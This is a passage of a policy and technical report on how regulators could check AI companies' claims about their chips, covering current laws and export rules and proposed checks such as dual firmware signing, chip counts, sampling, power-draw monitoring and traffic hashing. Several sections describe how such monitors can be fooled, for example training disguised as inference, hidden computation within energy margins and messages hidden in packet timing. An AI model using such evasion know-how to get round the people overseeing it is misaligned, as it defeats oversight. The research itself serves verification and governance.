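Governments can demand documents about how an AI company protects its models, and US export officials can ask for the location of its chips abroad. But none of the main AI rules in force or enacted by December 2026 expressly gives an inspector access to a chip's firmware or signing keys.

Each rule places its duties on an AI developer, a cloud provider or a chip maker. Google is all three when it runs Gemini on its own TPUs, so an official with authority over it in one role can question a company that also knows about the other two roles. But when Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, the official may have authority only over Anthropic, which doesn't hold the firmware keys.

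| Rule | Who has the duty | Who can ask or inspect | What they can see of the hardware | Penalty for refusing or lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI developer | European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents about the model's security | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large AI developer | State officials | Nothing specific | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
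| White House accord | Companies that signed | An outside auditor | Whatever the company agrees to | None in law |
| US export controls | Whoever exports the chip or holds it abroad | Commerce Department | Location, quantity and use | Civil or criminal penalties |
| Chip Security Act, not yet law | Mainly whoever sends the chip abroad | Commerce Department | Location, owner and user | Same as for export controls |

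### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as Gemini or Claude, and offer them in Europe. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The Act doesn't mention how a TPU starts or who can sign its firmware, but both affect that protection, so the Commission could reasonably ask about them.

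Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered independent evaluations and security, including protection against physical and human risks. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Arab48 reported on October 11 that the Commission was reviewing the replies and had not named the companies.

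Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer for documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that can include source code. A company that refuses either, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For Alphabet, with about $400 billion in revenue in 2025, the maximum would be about $12 billion.

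It is less clear what a company risked by ignoring the first round. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer simple requests about AI systems, which are finished products built on models, but it describes requests to model developers as binding.

The Commission doesn't want to rely only on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and that in extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These environments would help it find out what a model can do, but not what firmware runs on the servers where Google trains and operates the model. Articles 91 and 92 don't provide for inspectors to enter a data center. The Commission could ask Google for the source code of its TPU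 firmware, but it would have to rely on Google's assurance that the TPUs run that code.

Suppose the Commission asks Anthropic how it protects Claude on rented TPUs. Anthropic has the legal duty, but Google has the information, and Anthropic can pass on only what its contract entitles it to. The Commission might learn more by asking Google how it protects Gemini, since much of the answer would also apply to Claude if both models run on the same generation of TPU.

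### State laws, voluntary promises and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tiny fraction of a hyperscaler's revenue. The Act applies to developers, so a cloud provider that only rents out accelerators has no duties under it.

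Illinois's SB 315 goes further by adding independent audits. These give outsiders a reason to examine a company's records, but how much they reveal about hardware depends on their scope. If a developer promises in its safety framework that only approved software can run on its servers, an auditor checking the framework has to look for evidence of this, but doesn't have to ask about firmware if the framework doesn't cover it. An auditor of Anthropic would also face the same obstacle as the Commission, because other companies own most of the machines it uses.

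California's approach includes a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a regulator identify auditors and exclude unsuitable ones, but it doesn't give auditors access to any data center.

The main federal instrument is a voluntary accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026, and it covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, and Amazon and Microsoft are not among the signatories. An auditor under the accord could examine TPU firmware if Google agreed, but Google could refuse without breaking any law.

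Two AI developers have promised to go further. Anthropic committed in September to admitting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Such evaluators could learn a lot about how a model is trained and tested. But an evaluator at Anthropic could inspect a Trainium server only as far as Anthropic can, which is roughly to the point where Amazon's firmware begins. The same promise from Google would be more useful for this purpose, because Google's staff can access the signing records. The EU may also take up the idea, as the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for input on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

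Congress can demand documents more forcefully. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies, chips and data centers among the subjects that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate. A committee could use a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, to obtain Google's records of every TPU firmware release. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. But committees choose their subjects for political reasons, companies can contest subpoenas for months, and committees have no permanent inspectors to check the records against the machines.

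### Export controls on chips that nobody buys

US export controls apply to chips that cross a border, whether or not anyone sells them. If Google ships TPUs to its own data center in Singapore, that counts as an export.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, an Ironwood TPU about 37,000, and a Trainium2 about 10,000. The main category of controlled data center chips starts at 4,800, so all three should fall into it.

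A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 gives BIS more information about some of these shipments. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. These must include the product name, quantity, TPP, destination and companies involved, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

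BIS should therefore learn how many TPUs Google sends to its Singapore data center each month. This is one of the few cases where the law produces an official count of accelerators that their maker keeps. BIS can check shipments of Nvidia GPUs to Google by comparing the supplier's reports with Google's records of what arrived. When Google ships its own TPUs, both sets of records may be Google's, unless a manufacturer such as Broadcom handles the export. The reports also leave out chips in the United States and most other countries.

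An earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required a more complete count. It offered large American cloud companies a general authorization to build data centers in many countries, on the condition that each company place no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside a specified group of countries, according to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile. To prove it was under the limit, a company would have had to count all its advanced chips, including those it designed and never sold. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* also listed compliance with FedRAMP High, a US government security standard for cloud services, among the conditions. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

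### Renting chips to customers from restricted countries

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them in another country. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the cloud company shipped nothing to the customer.

The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). It applies when a data center abroad provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 Ironwood TPUs. A full system of 9,216 Ironwoods has about 28 times the threshold.

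Suppose Google sends 2,000 Ironwoods to its data center in Japan for its own work, which doesn't require a license under this provision. A year later it wants to rent 400 of them to a company with a Chinese parent. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 15 million, which is over the limit, so Google now needs a license. No chip has moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the rule contains no exception for data centers run by American companies. The rule also counts capacity across "linked" data centers that share work, so Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to check whether BIS might add their sites together.

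The rule makes companies that export GPUs question the foreign data centers they supply. If a data center doesn't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Google has the same duty when it exports TPUs to its own data centers, but then no separate supplier investigates the data center.

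The rule also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents TPUs in Iowa, because it covers exports to foreign countries and transfers within them. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed the legislation. The bill has not become law, but BIS claims that its regulations have restricted such rentals since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes that claim with open disbelief. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and BIS may change it afterward.

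BIS can inspect an exporter's records and visit sites abroad, usually with the host government's cooperation. These inspections check where a chip is, who uses it and how powerful it is. A TPU with secretly altered firmware would pass if its location and customer were permitted. Criminal penalties for willful violations can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison.

Other governments are starting to ask similar questions. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. If the final requirement covered only GPUs, it would miss TPUs and Trainium.

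### Would the Chip Security Act apply to TPUs and Trainium?

The United States will probably require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have some mechanism for detecting whether anyone has diverted them to a country such as China. The Chip Security Act, which would impose this requirement, was not yet law in early December 2026, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to put it in the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for more than half a century.

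The final wording was not yet public, though Eastland's sources expected only minimal changes. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered the House a fairly recent version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It applies to "covered" chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. A 2025 text from the House China Select Committee defines covered chips by their export classification, not by whether they are for sale. If the final bill keeps that definition, it would cover a TPU in Google's data center in Singapore or a Trainium chip in an AWS data center in Japan. The June version excludes all chips in the United States.

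It also exempts companies that manufacture chips without designing them. TSMC would therefore have no direct duty to install a mechanism, but Google and Amazon design their own chips, so they could not use this exemption.

The more important question is what counts as a security mechanism. Huizenga's text allows several kinds, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require:

- Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the approved site.
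- The chip exchanges signals with a trusted server at a known place, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is.
- An American company periodically declares that it can account for all its chips. It also has to certify that it keeps them under continuous and secure control, from operation and repair to disposal.

The text calls the last of these an attestation, but it is a company's written statement, not one signed by the chip. This suits a hyperscaler such as Google, which already controls its TPUs from installation to disposal and might meet the requirement for a foreign data center by periodically confirming that none are missing. Amazon could do the same for an AI Factory in a customer's building, if the Commerce Department considered its control there secure enough. A company that hands its chips over to buyers can't make such a statement by itself. Nvidia announced in early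 December that it would require certain cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

A hyperscaler's statement would have some value, since a false one would violate export law. The Commerce Department could also verify a chip's location and owner, keep a register of chips abroad and their users, and require information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding them. The register's purpose is to catch smugglers. It could also help an AI regulator, but it would not reveal what a chip computed. Officials could demand information about the tracking mechanism, which might include some firmware, but the text gives them no general right to examine the rest.

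Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so a dishonest operator could prepare for each one. The Commerce Department could correct this in its regulations.

Under the June text, those regulations would be due within a year. If the bill becomes law this winter, they should arrive around when Amazon plans to start selling Trainium. The Commerce Department could waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage. The defense bill is also set to include the AI Overwatch Act, whose provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies might remove some of the doubt about BIS's authority over rented chips.

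### What cloud security certificates test

Cloud companies often answer security questions with certificates from outside assessors. These assessors examine evidence, but they test general security practices or particular components.

| Certificate | What the assessor tests | Who pays the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether the company's controls, such as access rules, are well designed and, in a "type 2" report, worked over a period of months | The cloud company |
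| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a proper system for managing information security | The cloud company |
| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets the US government's security requirements | Usually the cloud company |
| FIPS 140 | Whether a specific cryptographic module, such as a key-storage device, meets a US and Canadian standard | The module's maker |

The company under review pays its assessors, which creates a conflict of interest, but the assessors have reasons to be careful. The accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports can lose their licenses, and government officials also review the results of FedRAMP and FIPS 140 assessments.

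Scope is a bigger limitation. In a SOC 2 report, the company's management describes the system and its controls, and the auditor tests them. An ISO 27001 certificate likewise covers the part of the business that the company chooses to include. A service that runs on TPUs can be in scope without anyone having examined how a TPU starts.

FedRAMP comes closer to the hardware because it requires checks on the integrity of software and firmware. An assessor could therefore ask how Google protects TPU firmware from unauthorized changes. But "unauthorized" normally means that the company didn't approve the change, so this control, like Titan, doesn't protect against changes that Google approves.

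FIPS 140 is the only one of the four that always involves examining a particular piece of technology, down to the firmware version. A laboratory checks, for example, whether the module uses approved encryption methods and protects its keys. If Google had a signing module validated, the certificate would be good evidence that a thief could not easily extract the firmware key, but it would not show what Google signed with that key.

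Auditors also work with samples. If a company makes 4,000 firmware changes in a year and an auditor picks 25 at random to see whether the right people approved them, each change has about a 0.6 percent chance (25 ÷ 4,000) of being picked. A sample of that size can show whether engineers routinely skip the approval step, which is what the auditor wants to know, but it would probably miss a single improper change.

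None of this shows what a particular accelerator was used for. An assessor might confirm that only authorized employees can start a job on a group of TPUs and that the system logs each job, but the certificate is valid whatever those jobs compute. To find out what they compute, a regulator would need complete logs from every site.

Certificates are most useful when the cloud provider and the AI developer are different companies. For example, Anthropic can read Amazon's SOC 2 report to learn about a supplier it doesn't control. That benefit disappears when Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, because the employees who use the chips and the managers who authorize their access work for the same company.

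## How could a regulator check a company's claims without relying on its word?

A regulator could share control of a company's root of trust, or it could collect evidence that doesn't pass through that root of trust. Shared control mainly helps confirm that machines run approved code. Outside evidence, such as chip counts and power measurements, can also help show whether the company has declared all its machines and what they computed. Most of these checks exist only as designs or laboratory experiments, and none of the experiments below used a TPU or a Trainium chip.

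Many of the ideas come from research on treaties between states. In his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a trace of the model they are training. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips and compare the traces with the company's training records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could eventually check one another in six largely independent ways, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary technologies. Baker and colleagues assume that a government may be helping to hide a violation. A national regulator has an easier task, because it can question a company's staff and punish false answers.

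### Requiring a second signature

Caliptra can already require signatures from both a chip's vendor and its owner. If an outside body held one of two required keys, Google could not install new TPU firmware on its own:

1. Google sends the outside body a new release and its source code.
2. The outside body examines the code and signs the release.
3. Google adds its own signature.
4. The TPU checks both signatures when it starts, and refuses the firmware if either is missing.

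The regulator still has to trust that the chip requires both signatures. Google designs the TPU, so it could include read-only code that accepts Google's signature alone under some secret condition.

Giving an outside verifier authority over firmware is harder for chips already in service, because manufacturers often fix the accepted firmware-signing keys permanently in the hardware. Baker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor normally approves a chip's firmware, and suggest that it may be possible to transfer this authority to the verifier by revoking keys. Google hasn't published whether its TPUs allow this.

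Google and the outside body could also share a single key. In RSA, a common signature method, the signature on a hash h is hᵈ, where d is the private key (the result is again a remainder after division by a large number). Each party holds one part of d:

d = d₁ + d₂, so h^d = h^d₁ × h^d₂

Each party computes its own factor without revealing its part of the key. Multiplying the factors gives an ordinary signature, so the chip needs no extra hardware to check it. But the parties have to create their parts of the key separately before Google manufactures the chips. Google presumably holds complete keys for its existing TPUs and can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

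Both arrangements slow down updates. If Google discovers a serious security hole and the review of its fix takes ten days, attackers get ten more days to exploit the hole. The outside body could instead sign urgent fixes at once and review them afterward. A harmful release might then run for a few days, but the outside body would already have a copy of it from Google.

### Logs and builds that outsiders can repeat

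Google already publishes a ledger of the programs in Private AI Compute. A similar log for TPU firmware would make it harder for Google to sign a special version for a few machines, if the verifier accepts only firmware whose hash is in the log.

A log can combine its entries into a tree of hashes, so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. If A, B, C and D are the hashes of four releases, the top of the tree is:

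root = hash(hash(A ∥ B) ∥ hash(C ∥ D))

The log's operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that C is in the log, Google supplies D and hash(A ∥ B) so that anyone can recompute the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. A dishonest operator could show different roots to different readers, so independent organizations have to compare the roots they receive.

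The log alone doesn't help if the logged firmware is harmful, so someone still has to examine the code. The Trusted Computing Group raises the case of a state forcing the company to install a compromised build.

An auditor could review the source code in a locked room at Google, so that it never leaves the company, then compile it with specified tools on a clean computer and compare the hash of the result with the one in the log. Ordinary builds often fail this comparison even when nobody has tampered with them, because a compiler may, for example, insert the current date into the file, which changes the hash. Google's engineers would have to remove every such difference. The auditor also has to trust the compiler, because a rigged one can add a back door when compiling harmless source code.

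### Checking attestations against the regulator's own lists

A regulator with hashes from its own builds could also run its own verifier, using those hashes as the reference values. Intel's service for Google Cloud, by contrast, gets its reference values for the underlying system from Google.

Google would still endorse the signing keys, so it could certify a key stored on a laptop as belonging to a TPU. To prevent this, an inspector could attend the production step in which each chip receives its identity and use their own device to record every new public key. The regulator would then have a list of genuine chips that didn't include the laptop's key, and could use it to count the chips.

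The regulator would still depend on the TPU's security hardware. Baker and colleagues doubt that such features in current AI chips are robust. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security hardware of leading companies, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Chip designers also have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security. If a flaw is in the circuits, a company may have to replace the chips, possibly millions of them.

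### Data Center Execution Assurance

An attestation normally shows which processor signed it, but not where that processor is. Location matters because researchers have extracted attestation keys through physical attacks, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with a genuine Intel server in a basement could do the same, and the server's attestations would still look valid.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a remedy called Data Center Execution Assurance:

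1. A confidential virtual machine starts, and Intel's hardware records measurements of it.
2. A TPM certified by the cloud company records overlapping measurements.
3. The verifier gets a signed report from each.
4. It checks Intel's and the cloud company's certificates and makes sure that the two sets of measurements match.

If someone combines reports from two different machines, the measurements should not match. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors.

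The proposal assumes that an independent company makes the processor. It also treats the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", on the grounds that a cloud company would lose more in reputation by attacking its own servers than it could gain. The second assumption is reasonable for a bank's customers who want to know whether the bank uses a reputable cloud. But a regulator investigating Google can't treat Google as disinterested, and on a TPU server both reports might come from Google's hardware.

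### A supervisor chip in a sealed box

Another proposal would add security hardware that the cloud company doesn't control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach flexHEG. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The processor could count the operations in a training run and confirm that they stayed below a limit without revealing the model.

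This would provide evidence about what a chip computed, which boot attestation can't. The regulator would have to trust the box and the maker of the supervisor chip. If Google designed the supervisor too, the regulator would gain little. An outside company would therefore have to design it, or both sides would have to examine it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers hardware built into new accelerators and hardware added to existing ones. The add-on hardware would matter most for Google, which already has a large fleet. But the hardware is still conceptual, and sealing every accelerator in a box would complicate repairs.

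### Counting chips from factory records

None of these checks would reveal the 20,000 TPUs at an undeclared site in the earlier example. Factory records from Google's suppliers might. TSMC could report how many wafers (discs of silicon that each hold many chips) it processed. The packaging contractor could report how many chips passed its tests, and Broadcom how many it delivered. The regulator would then compare the total with Google's declaration:

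chips made = in service + in storage + sold + scrapped + missing

Figures from the start of production are too rough for an accurate count of working chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that TSMC processes 10,000 wafers with 60 TPUs each. An estimate that 70 percent of the chips work gives 420,000 working chips, but if the true share is 72 percent, there are 12,000 more. Counting chips after the final tests avoids this problem, and serial numbers would let the regulator follow individual chips.

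Counting chips works even though Google designs them, because the count depends only on the manufacturers' records. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to please Google, but several of them would have to falsify matching records to hide a large number of chips. Some are outside the regulator's country, so the regulator might need another government's help. Counting is one of the cheaper checks because the manufacturers must already keep most of these records.

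### Inspecting a random sample of chips

A complete list of chips lets a regulator inspect a sample instead of the whole fleet. To check firmware, the regulator would draw serial numbers at random, and Google would immediately stop those machines so that it couldn't reinstall the approved firmware before inspectors arrived to seal them. The inspectors would then read the firmware from the memory chips with their own equipment and compare its hash with the approved one. If a TPU encrypts its firmware or stores it internally, the inspectors would again have to rely on Google to read it.

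Suppose a fraction f of the chips has been altered, and an inspection always detects the change. The probability that n random chips include at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, each inspected chip has a 99 percent chance of being clean. The chance that 299 chips are all clean is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 percent, so the regulator has a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

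| Share of chips altered | Chips to inspect for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

Sampling is therefore suited to detecting violations that need many chips, such as a large secret training run, but it is a poor way to find a single altered TPU in a system of 9,216. Inspectors would have to examine 95 percent of the chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

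The formula also assumes that inspection detects every altered chip it examines. If it detects only half of them, 299 inspections give a 78 percent chance of finding one when f is 1 percent, and the regulator needs 598 to reach 95 percent. A larger sample doesn't make up for an incomplete list, because a TPU at an undeclared site can never be drawn.

A function hidden in the design of every TPU would be present in any single chip, but finding it requires a much deeper inspection, and a method that misses it in one chip will miss it in all the others. Inspectors can grind a chip away layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. They usually compare the images with those of a "golden" chip known to be unaltered. If every TPU contains the function, no golden chip exists, so inspectors need Google's design files and an independent check of those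 files.

*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says that the subtlest changes to large modern chips are extremely difficult to detect by imaging. Inspectors can also measure a chip's electrical signals, but the paper reports that this typically finds only hidden circuits larger than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the original design. Even at the better figure, a circuit of up to 14 million transistors could escape detection in a chip with 140 billion transistors, like Maia 200. The logic of a complete Caliptra root of trust is about half that size. The detection figures are old, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

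### Recognizing training from its power use

Training and inference load a chip differently, and a sensor outside the chip can measure the difference without relying on the chip's firmware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip adjusts the model's weights.

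Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It still detected at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, which trained a small add-on to the model in short bursts between stretches of inference. Adding a rule that checked for the optimizer update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

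A classifier like this needs examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work on an H200 and flagged everything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This approach could suit TPUs, since the regulator would only need temporary access to Google's machines to make the recordings. But the method can fail if the recordings include training. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the hardest-to-detect form of disguised training, and nothing showed that it had failed. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody trains a model while they record, and later run training on purpose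 to test the monitor.

The experiment used one small model on one GPU. A cloud company would have to declare every kind of work it runs, and an alarm would show only that something undeclared was running, which might be harmless. If each TPU in a system of 9,216 had its own monitor, and each monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,000 false alarms an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm, but even a much lower rate would be hard to manage.

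A power meter for the whole building would be easier to install. It could reveal large training runs because they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes power use rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a detector that caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Runs using the best disguise escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of them over a whole day. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model.

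These results come from simulated power data. The method would be most useful at a site that Google had declared for inference only, because at a site where Google openly trains models, the regulator needs to know which model is training and how much computation it uses.

### Measuring the amount of computation

Power meters are much worse at measuring how much computation took place, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 GPUs. One operation in a common 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers involved. The cheapest hidden operation used about 0.51. A dishonest operator can declare work that normally needs a lot of energy, run it with cheap numbers and spend the difference on something else:

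most hidden operations = (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy of the cheapest hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the theoretical worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the GPU's capacity for the declared kind of operation. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without raising the measured energy above what honest use could produce.

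The limit falls to 5.9 percent if the regulator repeats the declared work on its own hardware and several other conditions hold. For example, the regulator must be able to observe the chip's clock speed, for which no deployable method exists yet, and the hidden work must resemble the two AI workloads the researchers measured. For TPUs, somebody would first have to repeat all these measurements.

### Recording the traffic in and out

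A secretly trained model has limited value if neither the model nor its answers can leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device on every data connection between an AI data center and the outside world:

1. The device computes a hash of all the data that pass through.
2. The regulator receives the hashes, and the company stores the original data.
3. The regulator later picks some of the hashes at random.
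4. The company sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks whether it produces the same output.

The sampling formula applies here too. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, a regulator who checks 3,200 at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. A company could try to hide messages in the timing of data packets or in unused fields, so the device also rewrites those. The device might leak the company's secrets to the regulator, so a passive splitter sends the company a copy of the light signal that carries the hashes. The company can then see exactly what the regulator receives.

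The method doesn't need an independent chip maker, but it does need guards to ensure that no data leave by another cable, by radio or on a disk. It doesn't stop a secret training run inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. A full installation would cost far more, partly because the company would have to store everything the device hashed.

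### Repeating some of the work

A regulator can test a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Google would regularly save a copy of the unfinished model and give the regulator hashes of the copy, the code and the data, so that Google couldn't secretly change any of them later. The regulator would choose a random interval between two saved copies. A secure facility would start from the earlier copy, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the later copy.

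Results may differ slightly even when the company is honest. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. AI chips perform huge numbers of additions in parallel, and their order can vary.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who repeats a GPU's work on an ordinary processor. They warn that the results may not match bit for bit even when the computation is correct. *EigenAI* (2026) claims identical results every time for inference on GPUs, but the claim comes from the system's own developers. If the regulator accepts small differences, a dishonest company may be able to hide something within that margin.

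A regulator checking TPU results on other hardware would need to know exactly how TPUs round and add, which Google would have to disclose. The regulator could buy TPUs instead, but they would probably run firmware signed by Google. It would still be difficult for Google to rig those TPUs, because they would have to detect the test and produce the particular false result that Google had declared.

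Repeating a company's declared work confirms that it took place, but not that the machines did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest adding up the unexplained chip-hours. A system of 9,216 TPUs provides about 6.6 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified work accounts for 95 percent of them, about 330,000 are left, equal to 36 hours on the whole system. Whether that is enough for a violation depends on the rule. Scher and Thiergart also call a data center that all parties trust "a tall order".

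### Which checks are ready?

The table gives a rough judgment of each check's cost and readiness for TPUs. Inspections and chip counts are possible now in principle, but a regulator would need the legal power to demand them.

| Check | What it helps to establish | Whom the regulator still has to trust | Cost to the company | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second signature or shared key | Approved code | Google as chip designer; the other signer | Slower updates | Known cryptography, mostly for new chips |
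| Log and repeatable builds | Approved code | Google's attestation; the auditor | Low for the log, moderate for the builds | Could start soon |
| Regulator's own verifier | Approved code | Google as chip designer | Moderate | Needs TPUs that answer outsiders |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Approved code in a known data center | An independent chip maker and the cloud company | Low | Prototype for Intel processors |
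| Supervisor chip | Actual use | The supervisor's maker | High | Concept |
| Factory records | Complete declaration | Suppliers | Low | Mostly existing records |
| Firmware inspection of a sample | Approved code | Whoever supplied the list of chips | Machines out of service | Depends on access to the firmware |
| Imaging of a sample | Unaltered circuits | Whoever checked the design | Destroyed chips | Very difficult |
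| Power measurement | Actual use | Whoever installs and guards the meter | Moderate | Experiments and simulations |
| Traffic recording | Actual use | Whoever guards the site | Storage and new equipment | Design |
| Repeating work | Actual use | The secure facility | Storage and disclosure | Partly developed |

A regulator could get evidence from people sooner than from most of this technology. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work among their six methods. They consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple to set up, but the success of both depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Tips and technical checks can support each other. If an employee reported an undeclared site, for example, the regulator could check factory records to see whether enough TPUs are missing to fill it.

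### The companies' objections

Cloud companies have good reasons to worry about their trade secrets. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, and a regulator would learn that number from factory records. Power measurements can reveal even more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical signals, so a leaked recording could help a competitor. A sealed device that reports only whether a check passed would reduce this risk, though someone would have to confirm that the device does nothing else.

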